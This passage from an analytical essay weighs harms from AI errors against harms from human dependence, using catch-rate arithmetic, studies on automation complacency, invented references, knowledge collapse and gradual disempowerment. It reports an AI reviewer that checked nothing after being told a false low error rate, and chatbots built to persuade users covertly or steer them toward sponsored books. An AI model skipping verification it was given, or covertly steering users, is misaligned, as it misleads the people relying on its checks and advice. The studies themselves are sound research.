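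At worst, people stop checking and the catch rate falls to zero. Uncaught errors then rise from N × e × (1 − c) to N × e, a factor of 1/(1 − c), which is 2.5 for a starting catch rate of 60%. In this example, less checking therefore cannot by itself cancel a fivefold drop in the error rate. Even with no checking, the newer model would leave 20 uncaught errors, half as many as the older model leaves at a 60% catch rate.

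Complacency can do the most damage where people start out careful, such as in a law firm where somebody looks up every citation. If people catch 80% of errors and then stop checking, the share they miss rises fivefold, which exactly cancels a fivefold drop in the model's error rate. If they were catching 90% before they stopped, the share rises tenfold.

Many people catch a much smaller share of errors to begin with. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers caught about a fifth of the chatbot's errors in the first experiment. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44%. If these groups stopped checking completely, their uncaught errors would rise by a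 factor of about 1.25 for the puzzle solvers, at most 1.5 for the physicians, and about 1.8 for the experts.

But accuracy often improves by much less than fivefold. From GPT-5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, wrong closed-book answers fell by only about a third. A fall in the catch rate from 60% to 38% would cancel that improvement.

The average damage per error can also change. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest, so the errors they missed tended to be smaller. This is somewhat reassuring when the error is a slightly wrong rating, but less so when it is in a drug dose, where one wrong digit can matter a great deal.

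Growth in use or stakes isn't capped the way lost checking is. In the example, the newer model does as much harm as the older one once use multiplied by average damage has grown by a factor of 2.2, whether one or both increase. Both could plausibly grow, since people who get good results from a tool tend to bring it more questions, and more important ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

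But more use is harmful on balance only if people would have done better without the model. The extra 2,000 answers in the table contain 36 uncaught errors, whereas people working alone would have made 200 errors if they got 10% of those questions wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore recommends measuring the *excess*, which is the share of finished work that contains an error when people use AI minus the share when they don't. The excess is negative when AI prevents more errors than it adds.

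### When does relying on a model pay?

Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough version of this comparison, since access to the chatbot added about 25 percentage points of accuracy when it was right and cost about 15 when it was wrong. If the model is right with probability p, access helps on average when

25p > 15(1 − p), which means p > 15/40, or 37.5%.

These people solved only about 46% of the puzzles alone, so they had more to gain from good advice than to lose from bad advice. A model that was wrong more often than right could therefore still have helped them.

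The calculation assumes that the two effects stay the same as the model's accuracy changes, but the gain and the loss would probably both grow, because people follow a model more often when they find it reliable. It also leaves out the time saved and any effect on skill, and it treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If the model instead tends to fail on questions where a mistake does ten times as much damage, the condition becomes 25p > 150(1 − p), and the model must be right about 86% of the time.

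Someone who copies every answer breaks even when the model is as accurate as they are, so a specialist who is right 95% of the time becomes less accurate by copying a model that is right 90% of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants would have broken even with a model less accurate than their own 46%, because they rejected wrong advice somewhat more often than right advice. Accepting the same model's answers unchecked can therefore be sensible for a novice but harmful for an expert.

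### Why people check less as models improve

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to watch it for mistakes. Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

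Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because operators so rarely have to step in. The comparison with language models is imperfect, since the half-hour limit on attention barely applies to someone who asks a chatbot one question and doesn't have to watch a dial for hours. It applies better to an employee who spends the whole day approving a model's output.

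That employee also has to find something rare. Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and that it has proved hard to reduce. Based on an experiment with 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

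People were about four times as likely to miss any given target when targets were rare, but their total misses fell by more than 90%. In 1,000 images, missing 7% of 500 targets means 35 misses, while missing 30% of 10 targets means 3. These results therefore don't support the conclusion often drawn from them, that rare errors are worse than common ones.

Searching images also differs from checking a model's text. A person who looks hard enough can see a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, but someone checking a quotation has to open the original, which takes time.

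Whether checking is worth the time depends on how often the model is wrong, which is the subject of Lijo's paper. In its main example, a worker receives a draft that may contain an error. If there is one, finding it takes five minutes on average, and each further minute of checking is less likely to reveal it. Fixing an error takes 10 minutes, while a missed one takes up 600 minutes later. The worker does best to keep checking until the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to about 0.85% (5 ÷ 590). After that, another minute of checking saves less than a minute on average.

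That stopping point does not depend on the model's accuracy. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each for about 12 minutes and will catch about 92% of the errors. If 2% contain an error, the worker should check each for about 4 minutes and will catch 58%. Either way, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The more accurate model saves eight minutes per draft, but the reduced checking exactly cancels the fivefold gain in accuracy. This is possible because the worker was initially catching more than 80% of errors. The worker should skip checking entirely only when the model's error rate drops below 0.85%. Below that rate, a more accurate model means fewer uncaught errors.

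A falling catch rate can therefore be rational, but it does net damage when people overestimate a model's accuracy. In Lijo's example, suppose the worker believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10%. The worker saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors, which cause about 46 minutes of extra trouble later.

This mistake is easy to make when a model improves in general but stays weak at particular tasks. Lijo describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants an ordinary-looking task, chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without GPT-4 got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60.0% for those who also had an overview of how to prompt it. Both groups with GPT-4 were faster. Overtrust would explain the lower accuracy, but so would a sensible decision not to check much when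 little was at stake. Lijo says the published data cannot distinguish the two.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés. Its theory was that people put in less effort as AI quality rises, so a high-performing algorithm may lead to worse joint decisions. According to a popular summary by Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

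Under the formula, uncaught errors can rise if a model is only slightly more accurate and people catch a smaller share of its errors. If the error rate falls from 10% to 8% and the catch rate from 60% to 40%, uncaught errors rise from 40 to 48 per 1,000 answers. Dell'Acqua's experiment is evidence that this can happen, but it predates the spread of chatbots and cannot show how common it is now.

Lijo also tested the effect of overtrust in 2026, with AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up each figure in company filings. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an uncaught error as 10 hours, which makes a full check worthwhile once more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it nearly always checked either all the figures in a brief or none. At a rate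 of 2%, it checked none in three quarters of the briefs. At 10% and above, it checked every figure.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when it had the true rate. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 briefs, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. These results come from one model following costs written into its instructions, so they are poor evidence about people, who may cut back on checking more gradually. But companies use models to check other models, and a reviewer that stops checking all at once is a risk for them.

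### When AI does better than experts alone

A decline in checking matters less if the model is much more accurate than the person who would check it. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. According to Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, the system uses a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and it revises its working diagnosis as results arrive.

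On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A physician who copied all its answers to the complex cases would have been wrong 17% of the time instead of 64%.

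Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, a person asked to decide which ones to accept "has been given an impossible task". A physician who is right about a third of the time on such cases would probably do harm by overruling the system whenever they disagreed with it. But they might still notice that it had been given the wrong patient's blood test, because that takes no special diagnostic skill.

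The size of the advantage probably depends on the setting. The journal's cases are unusually hard, and a general physician would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The researchers compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams. The cases were also simulated, so the study did not measure whether any patient would have recovered sooner. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%, a much narrower lead.

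A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence because it followed real patients. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan.

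| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first difference was statistically significant, but the fall in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%. So the programme missed a smaller share of cancers with much less human checking.

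The software analyses images and is not a language model, but the trial shows that less human checking can go along with better results. It probably helped that the software sent some scans to a second reader, instead of leaving people to decide when to be careful, and that a radiologist still read every scan. The women had their scans in 2021 and 2022, so the radiologists had presumably learned to read scans without this tool. The trial can't show how well radiologists trained with it would do.

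AI does not always make experts rush, either. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with AI support took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on diagnostic reasoning.

### If models never made mistakes

If a model were never wrong, there would be no uncaught errors however little people checked, so Stein's careless office worker would be safe from errors. The loss of skill would remain, and it would matter whenever the model was unavailable.

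The colonoscopy study allows a rough estimate of that harm. Detection fell by six patients in every hundred when doctors worked without AI. Suppose the tool caused the whole fall and is out of service 1% of the time. Doctors would then miss adenomas in about 6 extra patients out of every 10,000. That harm would be small compared with the benefit of a tool that misses nothing the rest of the time.

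The harm from dependence could grow over time. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Doctors who had never learned to find adenomas without AI would presumably do far worse in an outage than doctors who were out of practice.

A person taking over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A lawyer who suddenly had to take over a case an AI had handled for months would be lost at first, even with all their skills intact.

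It is also hard to establish that a model is never wrong. Lijo gives a standard statistical rule that to be 95% confident the error rate is below p, someone must check about 3/p answers and find them all correct. For 0.85%, that takes 352 answers. For 0.01%, it takes about 30,000, all on the same kind of task. The checkers must be competent to judge the answers, so a society that had lost this ability could not tell whether a convincing model was also perfect.

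### If users always checked

Suppose instead that models err as they do today, but everyone who reads an answer checks whatever they can. Most invented citations would never reach a court, but the checking would take time. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Lijo calculates that if someone reviews every output, even an instant and perfect model could make the work at most 3.7 times as fast.

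Even careful users could not protect everyone a model describes falsely. If a chatbot invents a scandal about a job applicant, an employer may check as well as anyone could and find no evidence either way. The employer might then choose somebody else, and the applicant would never learn why.

Other errors occur in text that nobody reads. A *software agent* is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching for information, editing files and sending messages. Its users usually see only the result. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps per task and gets one step in a thousand wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 18% of its tasks will include at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Many of those mistakes may be harmless, and the agent may correct some itself, but the user has little chance of catching the others as they happen.

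Reading an agent's steps afterwards helps less than people might expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people looked for errors in records of an agent's actions. When given the usual long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Even a user who finds an error may be too late to undo it, for example if the agent has already sent an email.

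## What could each harm do to a whole society?

A false statement can outlast the conversation it came from if other people copy it. A person who stops working things out also stops adding to what others can learn. The harm to a society could therefore be larger than the total harm to the individuals in it. Researchers have counted some of the copied falsehoods, but most claims about lost knowledge rest on formal models, and claims about how catastrophe could follow rest on argument.

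### Invented material in the scientific record

The best data are on scientific references. Yin estimates that papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Yin searched large databases for the title of every reference and identified those with no match. Some real references also have no match, usually because of formatting or gaps in the databases, so Yin used the unmatched share before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess.

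| Repository | Main fields | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology (journal papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The total for the year assumes that the trend up to August continued until December.

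A *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). That is only half of what Yin estimates for PubMed Central in a single month. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references that they identified as fabricated, while Yin's excess could include other unmatched references if those also became more common. The true level is therefore very uncertain, but both studies found rapid growth. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

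Smaller audits have had similar results. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified cases at a leading conference on computing education rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, though it still describes such references as relatively rare.

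Existing checks miss most invented references. Yin estimates that 78.8% of them got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. Yin also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of their invented references survived peer review and editing. Google Scholar has a growing number of entries that exist only because other papers cite the works listed. Someone who looks up an invented reference there may find an entry that seems to confirm it.

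An invented reference does not make a paper's findings false, and nobody has counted how many false claims spread along with the references. Yin argues that authors will copy invented references from each other's lists and that future models will learn them from the papers. Experiments by Shumailov and colleagues make the second worry plausible. Models trained repeatedly on their own output got worse and gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data. But developers can choose and filter what they train on, so these results do not establish that future models will degrade.

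Models that look things up may have a similar problem. In simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), models' answers collapsed when the documents they retrieved were their own. People can also feed a model's answers back to it. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write an article around its list. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, because a person wrote it.

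### The same wrong answer everywhere

People who work independently tend to make different mistakes. Suppose staff at 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of getting a question about a drug dose wrong. On a typical question, about ten clinics will be wrong, and a call to almost any other clinic would reveal the mistake. Now suppose all 1,000 copy their answers from one model that is wrong on 1% of such questions. The average number of errors is the same, but every clinic now makes them on the same questions, so calling another clinic no longer helps.

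Ibrahim and colleagues apply this argument to hospitals and public infrastructure that use the same system, and to financial firms whose models might misread the same news and set off a crash. These are possibilities rather than recorded events. Models from three companies all failed the same film question in a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, which is weak evidence that even competing models share errors.

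*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model of how AI systems pool people's beliefs to show that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject. Sharing one system also has an advantage, since its developer can correct an error for everyone at once after somebody notices it.

### Narrower knowledge

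A society could also lose knowledge without anyone believing anything false. In 2024 Peterson introduced the term *knowledge collapse* for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes the mechanism as a feedback loop. Models tend to produce what is typical of their training text, so people who rely on them mostly meet typical ideas. Those ideas influence what people write, which makes the training text for the next models narrower.

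In Peterson's formal model, people choose between traditional ways of learning and an easier one that uses AI. The narrowing of knowledge depends on that difference in effort. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) makes a similar point when it compares chatbots with libraries, which take more effort to use. Unlike a language model, a person can look for unusual sources, so knowledge need not collapse if enough people think those sources are worth the trouble.

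Evidence is mixed on whether AI makes people's ideas and writing more alike. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) note in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that essays written with ChatGPT resembled each other more in the small essay experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues. Yin cites a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Hao and colleagues found that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science as a whole.

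Ibrahim and colleagues go further and say that people who wrote with a model had less varied ideas even after they lost access to it. But in the experiment they cite, by Ashkinaze and colleagues, participants saw example ideas from ChatGPT or from other people before thinking of their own, and those who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection as a group. We can reasonably conclude that essays drafted with the same model will resemble each other, but not that their writers will keep thinking alike afterwards.

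### How private answers could shrink shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, all at MIT, describe a different kind of knowledge collapse, in which people stop producing knowledge because AI already meets their own needs. Their formal model makes four main assumptions:

- A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is worthless without the general knowledge.
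- Working through a case teaches people about that case and also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. People ignore this second benefit when they decide how hard to work.
- AI gives advice about the case but adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it.

A more accurate AI therefore gives people less reason to work through cases themselves. Each person may decide better today, but together they leave less general knowledge to the next generation. The stock of general knowledge X changes from one generation to the next as follows:

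next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + λ × I × e))

Here e is the effort each person makes, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how quickly knowledge goes out of date. People make more effort when general knowledge, X, is higher, because it makes learning about a case more useful. They make less effort as the AI becomes more accurate.

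Knowledge can collapse if the *elasticity* of effort is above 4. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When the stock of knowledge is already small, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people's actual effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

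If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at some positive level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. If the elasticity is higher than 4, a society keeps most of its general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise loses it all. Once the AI is accurate enough, such a society loses it all no matter how much it starts with.

In both cases welfare first rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls, because better advice about individual cases brings smaller and smaller gains while the loss of general knowledge does more harm. In this model, errors do not cause the fall, and a more accurate AI can do more harm even if people use its advice perfectly sensibly. This makes the model the clearest theoretical support for the strong dependence thesis.

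But nobody has measured the elasticity, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. An elasticity above 4 would mean that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than a third. An elasticity that high seems unlikely in medicine, where licensing rules require years of training, and more plausible for a hobby or household finances. Acemoglu and colleagues give medical training as an example of a rule that keeps effort up.

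The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is also doubtful. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's part in designing new proteins and extend the model to let AI produce general knowledge. If AI only partly replaces human effort, they get similar results, except that some general knowledge survives. Kallel and El Louadi add that people might use the time they save to work on harder problems and share what they learn. If most people did, the mechanism would fail.

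Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and never overlaps with the one before. Real societies have older people who can teach and some people who enjoy learning for its own sake. Robbins argues that including them would change the results about stability. Their omission could matter a great deal, because a few enthusiasts may preserve a skill that most people have dropped.

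Simulations by Collins and colleagues suggest another way a society could avoid harm from dependence. They started from *Rogers' paradox*, the finding that copying saves individuals effort but leaves the population no better off, because copiers depend on others to keep learning. The paradox persisted when people could also learn from AI. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), it disappeared when people who had copied something that failed then learned for themselves. A society may therefore be able to rely heavily on AI as long as its members notice failures and can still learn.

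Real-world data support only the first part of the mechanism, that people share less. The number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar decline on Wikipedia for topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company websites, where other people can learn less from it, rather than disappeared.

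### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible outcome much worse than a loss of knowledge. Its main claim is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Businesses need workers, who then have money to spend as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work more cheaply, people lose their leverage even if no AI system tries to seize power.

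Pay for work makes up about 60% of the American economy, so most households depend on income that AI could take away. States that live on oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens tend to give those citizens less attention. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that live on taxes from AI companies, based on this historical comparison.

They also argue that one institution cannot easily rescue another. If a government supported people who had lost their jobs, for example, those people would depend on the government while it depended less on them. Companies and countries that insisted on keeping people in charge would lose to competitors that did not. Each step is plausible, but no one has formally modeled the whole process or measured how far it has gone.

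Critics dispute several of the steps. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that all of humanity could lose power even if developers learned how to make AI do what people want. But it guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either a few people gaining extreme power or AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all, since well-designed AI might be less selfish and more competent than people.

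A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that the problem would be solved by corrigible AI, which does not resist when people correct it or shut it down. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that every AI system might follow its own instructions while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people need. A company could correct its AI at any time but have no commercial reason to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while institutions still needed people for important work, people would keep some leverage.

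In this argument, people would lose economic power mainly because machines did their jobs better for less, which could happen even in a nation of excellent doctors, lawyers and programmers. Weakened judgement would make this loss harder to prevent, because people who understand what is happening are more likely to vote, organise or pass laws against it. But understanding might not be enough, since Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat even people who see the danger.

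But dependence may speed up the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to spend less on training for work they think AI will soon take over. People would then become less competitive, which would give employers another reason to replace them. Frequent hallucination, by contrast, slows replacement down, because an employer who cannot trust a model's answers needs people to check them. Making models more accurate would reduce the harm from errors but also remove one reason institutions still need people.

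### Are dependent people easy to steer?

If people stop judging for themselves, whoever controls the models might be able to change what they think. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested part of this claim in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had registered voters in three American states use a chatbot for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight. One version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The remaining participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

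Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). One open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale based on three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested economic topics. Rarity does not explain everything, though, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did receive a covert argument were affected only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open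 one. Participants even became slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them.

The experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily change ordinary users' political views by slipping in a few remarks. It is weaker evidence about dependent users, because it did not measure dependence. People who trusted the chatbot beforehand changed their views more than people who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Four weeks is also a short time to become dependent, and participants knew they were in a study.

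Open persuasion clearly works in experiments. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But people have to talk to the AI before it can persuade them this way. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion on this scale outside experiments and found none.

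Steering may be easier when people ask a model to help them choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without being told that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. The book was free, so little was at stake, and people may have had no strong preference. But someone who habitually asks a model what to buy or whom to hire gives it many more chances to steer them than a political argument would. For dependent users, such steering is a more realistic danger than covert propaganda.

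### Can a society undo the damage?

A false record is usually easy to correct once somebody recognises the error. A journal can remove an invented reference, and software can search for others like it. Yin considers invented references among the easiest errors to detect because each cited work either exists or does not. A real paper cited for a claim it does not support is much harder to find, since a checker has to read and understand the paper. Corrections also miss copies, including any already used to train a model.

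The number of competent readers matters as much as the number of errors. The bad entries in the Scots-language Wikipedia lasted because few people who knew Scots looked closely. If dependence left fewer people able to judge medical or legal claims, false records in those fields would last longer too. False records damage skills less directly than dependence does, although students may learn errors from them.

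One person who loses a skill can often relearn it from people who still have it. A whole profession can do the same only if it keeps some teachers and enough real cases for beginners to practise on. If a profession lost a skill entirely, books and recordings would survive, but not the hands-on experience that Bainbridge feared later plant operators would lack. People who trained before language models will still be working for decades, though, so societies have time to measure skills and preserve the ones they need before those people retire.

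In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a society that completely stopped using AI would rebuild its general knowledge from any remaining amount if the elasticity were below 4. With a higher elasticity, it would recover only if its remaining knowledge were above the tipping point that applies without AI. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on AI to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent limit on the AI's accuracy. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that no older generation is around to teach.

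Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of human influence as "effectively irreversible". In their scenario, people might know exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to change it, because governments and companies would no longer need their work, taxes or consent.

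## Which harm do experts, users and lawmakers put first?

Nobody can measure harms that have not happened yet, so choosing between errors and dependence is partly a matter of judgement. In two large recent surveys, experts on AI risk rated errors as more severe than overreliance, and AI users complained about errors more often than about losing the ability to think. Lawmakers have also done more about errors than about dependence. But the experts' scoring scale left out lost skills, and users can notice a wrong answer more easily than a slow decline in their own judgement.

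### Expert ratings for the next five years

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the *Delphi method* in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, these included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk for large companies. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

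The study covered 24 risks, and experts scored only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. If an expert gave 50 points each to levels 3 and 4, the expected severity was 3.5.

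The experts expected false information to have a severity of 3.44 if companies and governments carry on as they are, which ranked it fifth of the 24 risks. Dangerous AI capabilities, races between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power ranked above it, with scores between 3.47 and 3.49. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came 20th. Loss of human agency and lack of capability or robustness, which also bear on the comparison, were outside the top five.

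The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval 8.9% to 18.1%), lower than the 16.6% to 21.5% they gave the other four risks. False information still scored nearly as high on severity because the experts expected it to do slightly more harm than the others in outcomes short of catastrophe.

Experts also scored a second scenario, in which companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. The chance of catastrophe from false information then fell to 7%, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Every risk, including overreliance, still had at least a 5% chance of killing a million people or doing comparable damage within five years. That seems very high for overreliance, which ranked near the bottom of the list, and suggests that the rankings are more useful than the probabilities.

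There are other reasons to distrust the probabilities. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some participants also nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. These biases probably raised the scores of most risks, so they matter less when comparing two of them.

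### Accidental falsehoods or deliberate ones?

The high score for false information supports the error thesis only if experts were thinking of models' mistakes. The definition they saw is consistent with that reading, since it describes AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". Deliberate disinformation campaigns were a separate risk, as were fraud and scams. PPC Land describes the category as covering both accidental and deliberate falsehoods, but the definition covers only inadvertent ones.

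Some experts seem to have made the same mistake. One gave false information a high score because of scams, which the expert estimated cost Australians alone about $10 billion a year. Another wrote that misleading information keeps fascist governments in power. More accurate models would do little about either problem, because scammers and propagandists deceive people on purpose. The score of 3.44 therefore overstates what these experts expected from accidental errors, though nobody can tell by how much.

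The expert who cited scams also said that global losses were well above "the catastrophic $20B level", but the catastrophic level on the scale was $100 billion. Experts on other risks also used the $20 billion figure, so at least a few experts were scoring against the wrong threshold.

Dependence is even harder to find in the results, because the study has no single category for it. Four of the study's 24 risks cover parts of hallucination and dependence.

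| Risk in the study | What the definition covers | Experts who claimed expertise |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | Accidental falsehoods that lead people to false beliefs | 71 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that fail or work unreliably, especially in critical uses | 127 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust, emotional or material dependence, unsafe use in emergencies | 111 |
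| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Handing key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered, becoming "cognitively enfeebled" | 127 |

Overreliance came 20th, but that ranking is a poor measure of how experts rate cognitive dependence. The category mixes failure to check AI output with emotional reliance on chatbots, while weakened judgement belongs mainly under loss of human agency. The comments on loss of human agency also range widely, and one concerns suicides among people who use AI as a therapist.

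A single incident can also count towards either harm. One expert defended a high score for overreliance by pointing to lawyers who had filed briefs with invented cases, which a different expert might well have counted as false information. Another made Stein's argument about learned carelessness, writing that AI tools are "nearly accurate", so people gradually stop being suspicious and then miss big errors.

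### A scale without lost skills

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the full scale, which describes ten areas of harm: physical injury, infrastructure, property, money, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, rights, democracy and privacy. None covers lost skills or weaker judgement. A doctor's declining ability to spot adenomas would count only once patients were injured or somebody lost money.

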